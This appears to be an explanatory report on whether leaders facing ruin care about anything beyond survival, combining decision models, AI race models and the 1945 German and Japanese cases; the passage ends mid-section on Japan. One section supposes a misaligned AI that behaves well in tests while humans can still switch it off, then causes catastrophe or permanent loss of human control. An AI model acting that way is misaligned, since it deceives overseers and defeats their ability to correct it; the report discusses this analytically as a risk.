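# Do Leaders Facing Ruin Still Care About Anything Beyond Their Own Survival?

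## What is a doomed leader, and what might one still care about?

A doomed leader is the head of a state, government or armed movement who believes that ruin (death, prison, exile or the total loss of power) is nearly certain unless something drastic works. Since the 1990s, political scientists have studied how that prospect affects decisions in war. They have focused mostly on the leader's wish to escape, and have written much less about what else such a leader might want, such as safety for a family or survival for a country. This gap matters because doomed leaders often still command armies, and in future they may also control AI systems that nobody can show to be trustworthy.

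### Losing office and losing everything

Most leaders who leave office come to no harm. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) collected data on 2,130 leaders from 164 countries who held power between 1919 and 2003, including what happened to them in the year after they left. Only about 8% of those who left under their country's normal rules, such as through an election defeat or a term limit, suffered exile, jail or death. Of those forced out against the rules, usually by a coup, a revolt or an assassination, 80% did: 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% died (shares are rounded). Defeat in war raised the risk of being forced out this way but did not change the risk of leaving under the normal rules. Goemans argues that a lost war convinces many people at once that the ruler is incompetent, which makes a coup easier to organise, and that a victorious army may remove the ruler itself.

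An ordinary loss of office is not ruin. A prime minister who loses an election keeps her liberty and often has a chance of coming back. Losing power counts as ruin only when the loss is total and permanent. Even then it is much milder than execution, and a leader who expects to lose office may behave quite differently from one who expects to die.

It is harder to say whether a leader who can go into exile is doomed. According to Krcmaric, in *I'll Be Back?*, exile has been the second most common fate of leaders after office over the past 140 years. In a separate working paper, Krcmaric contrasts two rulers whose capitals were threatened by advancing rebels. Idi Amin of Uganda fled in 1979 and lived out his days in comfort in Saudi Arabia. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya fought to the death in 2011, although several states had offered him sanctuary if he gave up power. A leader who has a safe place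 to go abroad, and believes the offer, is hardly doomed. The leader's own belief is what matters, because a leader may still expect a rescue when everyone else thinks there is no hope of one.

### Gambling for resurrection

The best-known idea about such leaders comes from Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. A chief executive knows more about a foreign war than citizens do, so they cannot tell whether a decision was wise when the executive made it. They can only look at how the war turned out and remove the executive if it went badly. That threat deters reckless leaders from starting wars, but it also leads a leader whose war is already going badly to keep fighting when well-informed citizens would stop, because stopping now means certain removal. This is gambling for resurrection, which means taking a risk that is bad on average because it offers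 the only chance of escaping ruin.

In a hypothetical example, a president is losing a war over 100 villages. If he settles today, the country keeps 60 of them and he falls from power. If he fights on, he has a 10% chance of winning, which would keep all 100 villages and his office, and a 90% chance of a rout that leaves the country only 20. Fighting on therefore leaves the country with 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 villages on average, less than half of what it would keep by settling. But a president who considers only his own position fights on, because settling means certain loss of power and fighting gives him a 10% chance of keeping it.

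If settling meant a quiet retirement and a rout meant execution, the president might well settle. If he expects execution either way, a rout would not make his punishment any worse. Goemans calls the punishment "truncated" because it has a ceiling, which the leader has already reached.

A leader who is likely to lose power can benefit from a gamble that widens the spread of outcomes without changing the average. Goemans and Fey (2008) study such gambles in *Risky but Rational*. They score the result of a war from 0 to 1 and assume that a better result makes each supporter more likely to back the leader, who survives if more than half stay loyal. With 200 supporters, their formula gives a leader whose war is heading for 0.4 roughly an 8% chance of survival. If that leader can find a strategy that is equally likely to end at 0.2 or 0.6, the average is still 0.4, but the chance of survival rises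 to about 46%. The leader is very likely to fall at either 0.2 or 0.4, so the worse result adds little danger, while a result of 0.6 makes survival very likely. Leaders who are doing well have an incentive to avoid risk, so the same person can be cautious one year and reckless the next.

Their historical case is Germany's decision of 9 January 1917 to resume unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. The generals had concluded that Germany would probably lose the war otherwise, though they expected the campaign to bring in the United States. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had resisted it for months as an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked the admirals where Germany would stand if they were wrong, they asked where he thought it would stand by autumn without the campaign, and suggested it would be exhausted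 and begging for peace. President Wilson asked Congress for a declaration of war on 2 April.

### Whose leaders gamble

If punishment drives the gamble, leaders who face worse punishment should gamble more. Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, compared democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes. Mixed regimes, according to the publisher's summary of his book on the argument, consist of several competing groups and shut a large part of the population out of power. He found that only their leaders were likely to lose power and also suffer exile, prison or death after either a moderate or a disastrous defeat, so they had no personal reason to accept a moderate one. Wars in which a mixed regime was losing lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides. In the later paper, Goemans adds that expected punishment explains why German and Russian leaders kept fighting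 a First World War they realised they were losing, while their chances of keeping office alone do not. Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, argue that leaders will concede more to get a settlement when the consequences of losing office are milder.

Responsibility for the war also matters. *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes* (Prorok 2015) summarises a study of rebel and government leaders in civil wars, which counts leaders as responsible if they held power when the war began or had political or family ties to the person who did. When the war went badly, responsible leaders were between 65% and 96% more likely to be punished than others. They were also 69% less likely to make concessions to end the war, and their wars were 315% more likely to end in major victory or total defeat. *Peace at What Price?*, a book on wars between states, contains a similar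 finding about punishment at home.

Prorok counts loss of power alone as a punishment, so not every leader she counts as punished was doomed. The dissertation behind the article, *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War* (Prorok 2013), uses a separate, earlier sample of 447 leaders. Of these, 43% suffered a punishment, ranging from a major split in their movement to death, and loss of power was the most common. For a leader whose war was going badly, her model predicted a 79% chance of punishment if the leader bore responsibility and 38% if not. She found the same pattern when she looked only at exile, prison and death.

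She also closely follows the case of Jonas Savimbi, who led the Angolan rebel movement UNITA from the start of the civil war in 1975. Settlement attempts in 1989, 1991 and 1994 all failed while he was leader. He died in February 2002, and his successor, Paulo Lukamba Gato, who had much less to fear from either his own side or the government, made peace that same year.

### The assumption underneath

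All of this work rests on a claim about motives. Goemans describes a generation of scholars who assumed, as a simplification, that leaders choose policies to stay in office. He adds that leaders also care about what happens to them afterwards, which widens the range of selfish motives but still leaves out unselfish ones. Prorok assumes that a leader's primary goal is to keep power and avoid punishment. Goemans and Fey assume that leaders care only about holding office, though they note that their results would not change significantly if leaders also cared about the outcome of the war. Sudduth (2020), in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, observes that many prominent theories of war rely on leaders' expectations of losing office, but that scholars know very little about how leaders are actually punished during a war.

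The assumption that leaders care only about their own survival is a useful simplification, but the statistics do not prove it, because other motives would produce the same behaviour. If the president in the example of the 100 villages didn't mind dying but belonged to a movement that saw any partition of the land as betrayal, he would value 60 villages no more than 20, and he too would take the 10% chance. Prorok's responsible leaders are the people who began a war, or their close associates, and they are probably the ones who believed in it most. Savimbi may have refused to compromise because he feared for his life, or simply because he wanted to rule Angola more than Gato did.

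### What may be left

Residual concern is any weight a doomed leader still gives to outcomes other than their own fate. The leader may care about family or dynasty, meaning the lives and fortunes of relatives or the continuation of a ruling house. They may care about the nation, meaning a country's people and their state, or about a cause, such as a faith, an ideology or a revolution. Some leaders care about their reputation after death. A leader may also care about humanity, including people on the enemy's side and people not yet born.

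Nation and cause are easy to confuse because leaders like to speak of them as one thing. In defeat a leader may have to choose between them, and a patriot will give up the revolution to save the country, while a true believer may do the reverse. Caring about reputation is a form of self-concern that extends past one's own death. It doesn't require affection for the people who will remember, but someone must survive to remember. Of the five concerns, only humanity automatically includes the enemy.

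None of these concerns always favours restraint. A president who cares about the villagers themselves will settle if he cares enough, and how much is enough depends on the odds and on what he stands to lose. A president who fears what the victors would do to his son may fight on to protect him.

Indifference means not caring either way what happens to others. Spite means wanting others harmed even without personal gain. An indifferent president and a spiteful one both fight on while they still have a chance, so their behavior looks the same. Once that 10% chance is gone, the indifferent president has no reason to continue the war or to stop it, but the spiteful one still wants the villages burned. The last months of a lost war are therefore better evidence of a leader's motives than the years before. Hitler and Hirohito both reached that point in 1945, and they ended their wars very differently.

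### Why an untrusted AI is a different kind of gamble

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. An untrusted AI is one whose users cannot tell whether it is misaligned. Good behaviour in tests does not settle the question, because a capable system with the wrong goals could behave well for as long as people were able to switch it off. Suppose a losing government gives an untrusted AI control of its weapons, cyber operations and arms factories, and lets it act faster than any officer can check. If the AI does what its users want, it may win the war for them. If it is misaligned, the government has armed a system that it cannot correct and that its enemies may also be unable to stop. The result could be catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control to AI. In an ordinary war one side wins and most people on both sides usually survive,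 whereas a catastrophe would also fall on the winners, neutral countries and the leader's own children. A doomed leader with no residual concern has no reason to weigh these harms, because the leader's personal penalty cannot get any worse.

### Reading the evidence

No leader has yet faced that choice, so the evidence has to come from older cases. Motives are hard to infer from these cases, but three questions help.

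What a leader's restraint or destruction shows about his values depends on what he gained or gave up by it. A ruler who spares a city he had no reason to burn shows nothing about what he values, while one who gives up a chance of survival to spare it tells us more. Likewise, destruction is evidence of spite only when the leader gained nothing from it. Doomed leaders are hard to judge this way, because someone who expects to die next week has few things left to give up.

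Fear, lack of means or hope of rescue may explain a doomed leader's conduct as well as concern for something beyond survival does. Gaddafi's refusal of sanctuary might show devotion to his cause, but it fits equally well with distrust of the offers or a belief that he could still win. Leaders who hold back may do so only because their officers have stopped obeying. The German decision of 1917 is ambiguous in another way, because people who identify themselves with the state may not distinguish its survival from their own. Goemans and Fey argue, with a good deal of evidence, that the ruling elite needed large gains from the war to buy off the population and stay in power, but Bethmann Hollweg said that Germany's existence was at stake.

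An account is less reliable when the witness has something to gain from it. Bethmann Hollweg's and Ludendorff's memoirs, which Goemans and Fey quote, came out after the defeat, when both men had reputations to defend. Records from the time deserve more trust, such as Field Marshal von Hindenburg's note of 8 January 1917, the day before the decision, that the commanders were counting on war with America. Sometimes every witness has a stake. When Amin's troops invaded Tanzania in 1978, Milton Obote, the former president in exile there, called the invasion a desperate attempt by Amin to escape the consequences of plotting against his own army. Amin called it a precaution against infiltrators. Tanzanian commanders then reported finding the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where no Tanzanian troops had been, and concluded that Amin's side had executed them as mutineers. Their report supports Obote,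 but they were at war with Amin.

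## How strong must the concern be to stop a gamble?

The president who was losing a war over 100 villages would have to care only a little about the villagers to settle. Fighting on loses the country 32 villages on average and gives him a 10% chance of staying in power, so it is worthwhile for him only if he values his office more than 320 villages (32 divided by 10%). The whole country has 100. Even a president who would give up every village to be sure of keeping his office should therefore settle, given his own priorities, because fighting on gives him only a small chance of keeping it.

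Giving an untrusted AI control of a war adds the possibility of catastrophe, which the village example lacks, so the sum needs a few more terms.

### A simple model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

A doomed leader can refuse a gamble or take it. Refusing means certain ruin, which has a personal value of 0 for the leader, while rescue has a personal value of 1. The gamble rescues the leader with probability *s*, causes catastrophe with probability *q*, and otherwise ends in ordinary defeat, just as refusing would. Catastrophe and ordinary defeat both have a personal value of 0 because the leader's punishment cannot get any worse. A leader who cares only about personal survival therefore values the gamble at *s* and takes it whenever *s* is above zero.

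Now add something else the leader cares about, such as a nation or a family, and score how well it fares. Ordinary defeat scores 0, rescue scores *G* points and catastrophe scores minus *D* points. On average the gamble changes the score by *sG* − *qD*. The leader gives each point a weight *w*, measured against the value of 1 for personal rescue. A weight of zero is indifference and a negative weight is spite. The leader gambles if this total is above zero:

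*s* + *w*(*sG* − *qD*)

When *qD* is larger than *sG*, the gamble is bad on average for whatever the leader cares about, and a large enough weight will make the leader refuse. The smallest such weight is the threshold weight:

*s* / (*qD* − *sG*)

When *sG* is as large as *qD* or larger, no weight is enough.

Suppose the gamble has a 20% chance of rescuing the leader and a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, and that catastrophe is 10 points worse than defeat. Suppose also that the leader cares about children who live safely abroad and would do equally well whichever side won, so *G* is 0. The threshold weight is 0.2 / (0.1 × 10) = 0.2. At that weight, the ten-point loss counts as 2, so the leader minds catastrophe twice as much as they want to be rescued, which offsets rescue being twice as likely.

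| Chance of rescue (*s*) | Chance of catastrophe (*q*) | Gain from rescue over defeat (*G*) | Loss from catastrophe below defeat (*D*) | Threshold weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | none is enough |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

### Why more concern does not always help

If the children live in the capital and the victors might kill them, rescue is much better for them than defeat. When *G* is 4, the threshold weight is five times as high as before. When *G* is 5, the 20% chance of saving them balances the 10% chance of a catastrophe, and concern for them no longer counts against the gamble. Above 5, the more a parent loves the children, the more attractive the gamble becomes, so a parent who would happily die for them would take it.

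What a leader cares about therefore matters as much as how strongly they care. A nation or a cause may do much better under victory than under defeat, so *G* may be large. Humanity as a whole usually has less at stake in who wins, although a leader who believes the world needs their revolution would disagree.

Some leaders believe that defeat would destroy everything they care about. Hitler reportedly remarked in 1945 that if the war was lost, the nation would perish. For someone who believes this, catastrophe is hardly worse than defeat, so *D* is close to zero. Lowering *D* from 10 to 1 raises the threshold weight from 0.2 to 2, and if *D* is zero, no amount of devotion to the nation would make the leader refuse the gamble.

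A leader who underrates the risk of catastrophe needs a stronger concern for others to be stopped from gambling. If the true chance of catastrophe is 10% but the leader believes it is 1%, the threshold weight is 2 instead of 0.2. A leader with a weight of 1 would then gamble, despite caring five times as much as the true odds require. Overrating the chance of rescue has a similar effect, and a desperate person may easily do both. Someone who believes in a 40% chance of rescue and a 5% chance of catastrophe has a threshold weight of 0.8.

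In the model, an offer of exile could also reduce the concern needed to stop the gamble. Suppose that a safe life abroad has a personal value of 0.1, and that the leader can have it only by refusing the gamble. The leader who gambles now gives up 0.1 for a 20% chance of 1, which halves the gamble's personal advantage and lowers the threshold weight from 0.2 to 0.1. If exile is worth 0.2 or more, even a leader who cares about nobody else has no reason to gamble. This fits the argument of Debs and Goemans, but exile has this effect only if the leader trusts the offer and expects to lose it by gambling.

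### When nothing can rescue the leader

If *s* is zero, the total is −*wqD*, and a leader's own survival does not affect the decision. A concerned leader refuses, however small the concern, because the gamble can only make things worse. An indifferent leader has no preference. A spiteful leader goes ahead, because a negative weight makes the harm count as a gain.

Suppose a gamble has a 20% chance of rescue and a 10% chance of catastrophe, with a *G* of 0 and a *D* of 10. Leaders with weights of 0.1, zero and minus 0.1 all gamble. Without the chance of rescue, the leader with a weight of 0.1 stops. This gives a test of motive, because a concerned leader would not release an AI system that can no longer win the war.

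The test is harder to apply to real people, who may still hope for a rescue. Leaders may also have reasons for destruction that are neither selfish nor spiteful. A commander may blow up bridges to slow the enemy while refugees escape, or fight to the last believing that the example will inspire a later generation. A leader who believes the nation is finished anyway, so that *D* is zero, may behave exactly like one who never cared about it.

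An indifferent leader is the hardest to predict. Such a leader has nothing at stake either way, so small things could decide the choice, such as an aide's advice, a wish for a quiet last week or the trouble of drafting the order. Indifference might also make the leader easy to talk out of the gamble.

A leader may also care about some people, such as their own citizens, and hate others, such as the enemy's. Catastrophe would harm both groups, so the leader's choice depends on which feeling is stronger. A leader who hates the enemy might still refuse to destroy the world because their own grandchildren live in it.

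### What race models call enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety precautions between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

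Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes disaster more likely. Balancing these effects, each team chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1 (full safety). With two teams, a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. Lowering enmity to 0.75 cuts the chance of disaster to one in three, and lowering it to 0.5 removes the risk. With five teams, however, an enmity of 0.5 leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

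Armstrong and colleagues also tried versions in which each team knows its own capability or every team's. Lower enmity reduced the danger in all of them. Adding teams usually increased it, and the race was always safest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own.

The doomed leader of the simple model also has a level of enmity. Enmity is the gap between one's own success and a rival's, as a share of the gap between one's own success and disaster. The leader values rescue at 1 + *wG*, ordinary defeat at 0 and catastrophe at −*wD*, so the leader's enmity is (1 + *wG*) / (1 + *wG* + *wD*). For a leader with no residual concern this is exactly 1, even if the leader bears the rival no ill will and most of the country would accept defeat calmly. Residual concern for something that would do equally well under victory and defeat lowers enmity. If the weight *w* is 0.2, *G* is 0 and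 *D* is 10, enmity is 1/3.

The leader gambles if enmity is greater than *q* / (*s* + *q*), the share of catastrophes among outcomes other than ordinary defeat. Here that share is 0.1 / 0.3, or 1/3, so a weight of 0.2 is just enough.

The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* contains a matching calculation for countries or companies that are not facing ruin. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, an agreement not to build becomes possible once the chance of doom reaches 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. A leader facing ruin could use the same arithmetic, but a 10% chance of doom would stop them only if they minded doom at least 9 times as much as they wanted their own rescue.

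A leader with high enmity can also do harm without building the AI. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team in Armstrong's model wins, but it has to cut its precautions until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to overtake. With a lead of 0.5, it can keep full safety if the runner-up's enmity is 0.5, but only half if that enmity is 1. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but only the runner-up's affects how much safety the winner can keep. A doomed leader in second place could therefore push a cautious rival into taking a 50% risk of disaster.

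They leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer disaster to a rival's victory, a preference this report calls spite.

### When a laggard cuts corners

A doomed leader is likely to be the weaker side, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) analyzes the weaker side's choices in detail. In the model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait or deploy. If it deploys, it can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or, with enough knowledge, a weaker and safer one. Deployment is safe once the state has fully mastered the technology. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and disaster −1.

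They find that the laggard deploys early only if enmity is high and its inferior technology has a decent chance of working. If either is too low, the laggard waits, however high the other is. They compare this to a footrace in which runners who are too far behind give up, while those a little closer know they can still win by cutting corners. A race with a frustrated but capable laggard can therefore be more dangerous than a close one. Enmity also stands out among the factors they vary because it sometimes raises the risk of disaster but never lowers it.

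The doomed leader's rule has nearly the same form. The leader gambles if enmity × (*s* + *q*) is greater than *q*. In the Stafford model, *s* + *q* corresponds to the chance that an early deployment either wins or causes a disaster. In one worked example, that chance is 50% for a laggard and enmity is 0.3, so under the simple rule the laggard deploys when the risk of disaster is below 15%. In the full game, which has many periods and chances to learn, the threshold is about 17%.

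A laggard state that waits may catch up, which is why a hopeless laggard prefers to wait. But waiting ruins a doomed leader, so one with no residual concern will gamble on any chance, however small. Stafford and colleagues also assume that enmity is below 1, because the leaders of rival states might each prefer the other's domination to annihilation in a nuclear war. That assumption is reasonable for a state, but a leader whom the victors will hang may not share the preference.

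In both models, safer technology can raise the risk of catastrophe, because making a nearly acceptable gamble a little safer may lead someone to take it. A doomed leader with a weight of 0.3 refuses a gamble with a 10% chance of catastrophe because that weight exceeds the threshold of 0.2. If engineers halve the chance of catastrophe, the threshold rises to 0.4 and the leader accepts, which raises the risk from zero to 5%.

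In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would choose to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost every economically useful task. They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and allow catastrophe to be worse than winning is good. Suppose that the loser gets nothing, that the frontrunner would win 90% of the time if both sides paused, and that technological uncertainty is at one of the lower levels they consider. Under their formulas, the laggard then pauses only if it considers catastrophe at least 3.7 times as bad as victory is good. The frontrunner pauses once that ratio reaches about 1, even if the laggard races. Between those ratios, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, a pattern they call "Subversion".

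With a weight of 0.2 and a *D* of 10, a doomed leader considers catastrophe only twice as bad as rescue is good, and would race. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat nations as single rational actors, and that politicians trying to keep power may act against their country's long-term interest.

Fear of losing their own future can be enough to restrain rivals who have one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that both lose all future profits if a disaster occurs. If the risk is high enough, racing at full speed for ever is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by slowing down. Valuing the future more also makes restraint easier, as would caring about the harm to society. A doomed leader expects no future profits or years in office, so only residual concern could restrain them.

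In the restrained equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh study, the firm that is behind still races until it catches up. This isn't reckless in their model, because only the most advanced capability creates danger. But a government that is behind can create danger by handing its weapons to an AI it cannot check.

### Limits of the model

The simple model adds the leader's own fate to everything else, which assumes that a leader would always trade one against the other. Some people would not: a mother may refuse any risk to her child at any odds, and a ruler who identifies himself with the state may be unable to imagine the country surviving without him. Adding also lets very large harms dominate the decision. If catastrophe is 1,000 points worse than defeat instead of 10, the threshold weight falls to 0.002, and almost any concern, however slight, should stop the leader. A leader who feels extinction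 as hardly worse than the loss of a city would not react that way.

It also assumes the probabilities are known. Nobody can currently measure the chance that an untrusted AI will cause catastrophe, so the leader has to guess, and that makes it easier to choose the figure they would like to be true. Uncertainty alone doesn't change the calculation, because a leader who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 19% should treat it as 10%.

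The assumed prize may also be too small. A commenter on the LessWrong essay points out that a powerful AI could offer someone in power an escape from ageing, which is worth much more than staying in office. A larger personal prize makes every other concern count for less in comparison.

Refusing may not be safe either. The model assumes that refusing leads only to defeat, but the enemy may be about to use an untrusted AI of its own. If refusing leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe from the other side, the gamble adds only five percentage points to the risk and the threshold weight doubles to 0.4. If the chance is 10% either way, no amount of concern about catastrophe is a reason to refuse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this argument about a race to build AI at roughly human level. Because every player bears the cost of a catastrophe no matter who causes it,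 its size has no effect on whether to deploy. Such races can also happen without desperate leaders. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that in a large enough market, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off.

People may not follow the odds at all. In Fernández Domingos and Han's (2026) *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more immediately, but increased the chance of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. In an analysis not planned in advance, players took more risks after their opponent had done so, and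 also when they were behind. The evidence for the effect of being behind is weak, since it was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, so we can't tell from this experiment whether concern for anyone else would have held the players back.

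## What did the leaders of Germany and Japan do when defeat was certain in 1945?

By the spring of 1945 Germany and Japan had lost the Second World War, though both still had millions of men under arms. The Allies demanded unconditional surrender from each. Adolf Hitler refused, ordered his officials to wreck much of what Germans would need to live on, and killed himself on 30 April. Emperor Hirohito accepted defeat in August, before the Americans had landed on Japan's main islands, and stayed on the throne. The records only partly support the conclusion that Hitler acted from spite and Hirohito from concern for others once no gamble seemed able to rescue them, because Hitler may still have hoped for a rescue and Hirohito may actually have had one.

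### Hitler's order of 19 March

On 18 March Albert Speer, the armaments minister, sent Hitler a memorandum predicting that Germany would certainly collapse within four to eight weeks. Speer argued that the leadership should disregard its own fate and preserve the nation's means of life, however primitive. He wrote that nobody had the right to destroy factories, mines or power stations, and that if the enemy wished to ruin Germany, it alone should bear the shame.

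The next day Hitler ordered the destruction that Speer had argued against. The order covered military transport and communications, industrial plants and supply depots throughout the Reich, and anything else of value that the enemy could use at once or in the foreseeable future. It later became known as the Nero Decree, after the Roman emperor whom legend blames for burning Rome. Hitler's stated reason was military. He called it a mistake to think that Germany could use these facilities again after retaking lost territory, because the enemy would leave nothing but scorched earth when it withdrew. Taken literally, this implies that he still expected to retake the territory.

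In June 1946, when the Allies were trying him for war crimes, Speer described the orders that followed. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT*, he testified that the Gauleiters, the Nazi Party's regional chiefs, were to destroy waterworks, gasworks and stores of food and clothing as well as industry. The army was to destroy every bridge, railway, ship and locomotive, and the stated aim in one decree was a "traffic desert". On 23 March Martin Bormann, Hitler's party secretary, ordered the population of the threatened regions to move to the centre of the country, along with foreign workers and prisoners of war. Speer said these millions of people would have gone on foot, with no provision for feeding them, and the result would have been an unimaginable famine.

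The best-known evidence of Hitler's intentions is a letter Speer wrote to him on 29 March about their conversation on the evening of 18 March. Speer recalled that, "unless I misunderstood you", Hitler had said the nation would perish too if the war was lost. In Speer's account, Hitler said that there was no need to consider what the people would require for even the most primitive existence, and that it would be wiser to destroy those things, because the nation had proved the weaker and the future belonged to the stronger nation in the East. He added that those who survived the fighting would be the inferior ones anyway, since the good had fallen.

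The words Speer reported amount to a judgment that the survivors did not deserve to live. If Hitler said them, he was no longer simply a patriot who thought defeat would be the end of Germany, because such a person might see no point in sparing the waterworks but would grieve for the people who drank the water.

Speer is the only source for the conversation. He reported the remark at the time in a letter to Hitler, so he did not invent it for the court, and it is hard to see what he would have gained by making it up when writing to Hitler himself. But Speer also testified that Hitler refused to accept the letter, so there was no reply confirming or disputing the remark. Later writers often don't mention that the remark is known only through Speer. Shoji's *Japanese Termination of the Pacific War*, for example, quotes it directly as Hitler's and cites a book by Sebastian Haffner. Speer also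 said that in the summer of 1944 Hitler had told the Gauleiters that if the German people were defeated, they would have been too weak and would deserve only collapse. He named Baldur von Schirach, a fellow defendant, as his witness.

Hitler stood to gain more from destroying some of the order's targets than others. Blowing up a bridge delays an army, but destroying a waterworks or a clothing store hardly does. The enemy's use of a factory "in the foreseeable future" could not affect a war that had a few weeks left. In court, Speer rejected the most sympathetic explanation for fighting on, that the army was holding off the Soviets so that refugees could escape. He pointed out that until mid-April most of Germany's last reserves of armour and munitions went to the western front.

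The next explanation to rule out is that Hitler still hoped to win. Speer's lawyer reminded the tribunal that General Alfred Jodl, one of Hitler's closest military advisers, had testified that Hitler knew the situation was hopeless. But Shoji says Nazi leaders were delighted when President Roosevelt died in April, more than three weeks after the order, because they believed his death would turn the war in their favor. I suspect that many in Hitler's circle knew the war was lost but still hoped for a miracle.

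Speer's account of what happened next fits badly with a leader who wanted revenge. On 29 March, Hitler confronted him with reports that Speer was openly calling the war lost, and gave him 24 hours to say otherwise. Speer never did, but he promised that Hitler could rely on him, and the next day Hitler put him back in charge of the demolitions. A leader determined to destroy Germany would hardly have given the job to the one minister who had argued against it in writing. Hitler may have been deceived by the promise, or he may have cared more about a show of loyalty than about whether the waterworks were blown up, which would be closer to indifference than to spite.

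### The people who obstructed him

Speer claimed that he stopped the supply of industrial explosives in February, had the stocks in the Ruhr thrown down the mines, and issued machine pistols to important plants so that their staff could hold off the Gauleiters. He also claimed that, once Hitler had restored his authority, he reissued his old orders protecting industry without showing them to Hitler. On 5 April, by his account, he sent out six orders to preserve railway lines under the name of a general at the high command, which he had no power to do.

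Speer said that others helped him. General Heinz Guderian, the army's chief of staff, joined him in mid-March in trying to limit the demolition of bridges, but Hitler refused and demanded more. Speer added that Hitler had eight officers shot for failing to destroy a bridge and announced it in the armed forces bulletin as a warning. The warning seems to have worked, because the army went on blowing up bridges, and Speer admitted that people could see the results all over Germany, Austria and Poland. An official in Bormann's chancellery delayed the evacuation orders. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands, had already limited his administration's compliance with an earlier order to lay the country waste, and Speer said that he showed great understanding when the two met around the start of April.

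The most famous obstruction of Hitler's orders came in August 1944, after he ordered that Paris must not fall into enemy hands "except as a field of ruins". Dietrich von Choltitz, the German commander there, surrendered the city without destroying it and later claimed that the order had made him realise Hitler was insane. The French historian Lionel Dardenne calls this version a "self-serving fantasy".

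Historians distrust Speer for much the same reason. He was on trial for his life when he told the story, and afterwards he had a reputation to protect. His testimony was also inconsistent. He told the court that disciplined Germans would probably carry out the destruction orders, but he had just said that taking reasonable measures against official policy after January 1945 was neither very difficult nor very dangerous. He needed the first claim to show that his resistance mattered, but the second makes it look much less brave. He also described a plan to kill Hitler in February by feeding poison gas into the ventilation of his bunker, which he gave up when a four-metre chimney was built around the air intake. A colleague, Stahl, confirmed in writing that Speer had asked him for gas, but only Speer could say how serious he was. Speer later claimed that he had confessed his disobedience to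 Hitler in the bunker on 22 April and that Hitler had let him go. The historian Richard J. Evans has called this account "pure invention".

Many officials had self-interested reasons to obstruct orders to destroy factories. A mayor, factory manager or governor expected to survive the war and to need water, work and perhaps the goodwill of the victors afterwards. Savimbi's successor in Angola was in a similar position. The obstruction is therefore weak evidence of selflessness, since saving the factories served both the nation and the officials who saved them.

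Obstruction also had limits. Speer testified that Hitler's leading advisers never jointly asked him to end the war, because they saw themselves as either people who took orders or experts. On 21 April, Speer recorded a radio speech in Hamburg with instructions for the final phase, but the station's officials wanted to broadcast it only after Hitler's death released them from their oath. Germany surrendered a week after Hitler died.

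### The nerve agents Germany did not use

German factories had also produced nerve agents, which were far deadlier than the gases of the First World War, but the army never used them in battle. Moral scruples are unlikely to explain this, since the regime was murdering Jews in gas chambers.

Speer testified that from February 1945 Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, urged Hitler to withdraw from the Geneva Convention and fight on without regard for any international agreement. Hitler was in favour, but the plan failed because military leaders resisted it. Speer heard this secondhand from Goebbels's state secretary, and the episode did not concern gas specifically. Still, it suggests that the generals could block some things Hitler wanted.

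Fear of retaliation would also explain why Germany did not use gas, since the Allies controlled the skies over the country and could have used gas in return. But that fear should have faded for a leader who thought the survivors were worthless. If Hitler held back because he feared for German cities, the remark in Speer's letter cannot fully describe his attitude. Germany's restraint is not evidence of his values if his officers held him back. Because the case is ambiguous, it should not count as evidence that Hitler still had some concern for humanity.

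### A war aim that could survive defeat

Japan's leaders defined their goal in the war in a way that allowed them to stop fighting. That goal was to preserve the national polity, or kokutai, which meant the state as embodied in the imperial house, and the term was vague enough for everyone to support. Bix (2005), in *Japan's Surrender Decision and the Monarchy*, writes that most Japanese did not know what it meant, although it had been a legal term since 1925 and right-wingers had used it during the 1930s to intimidate their opponents.

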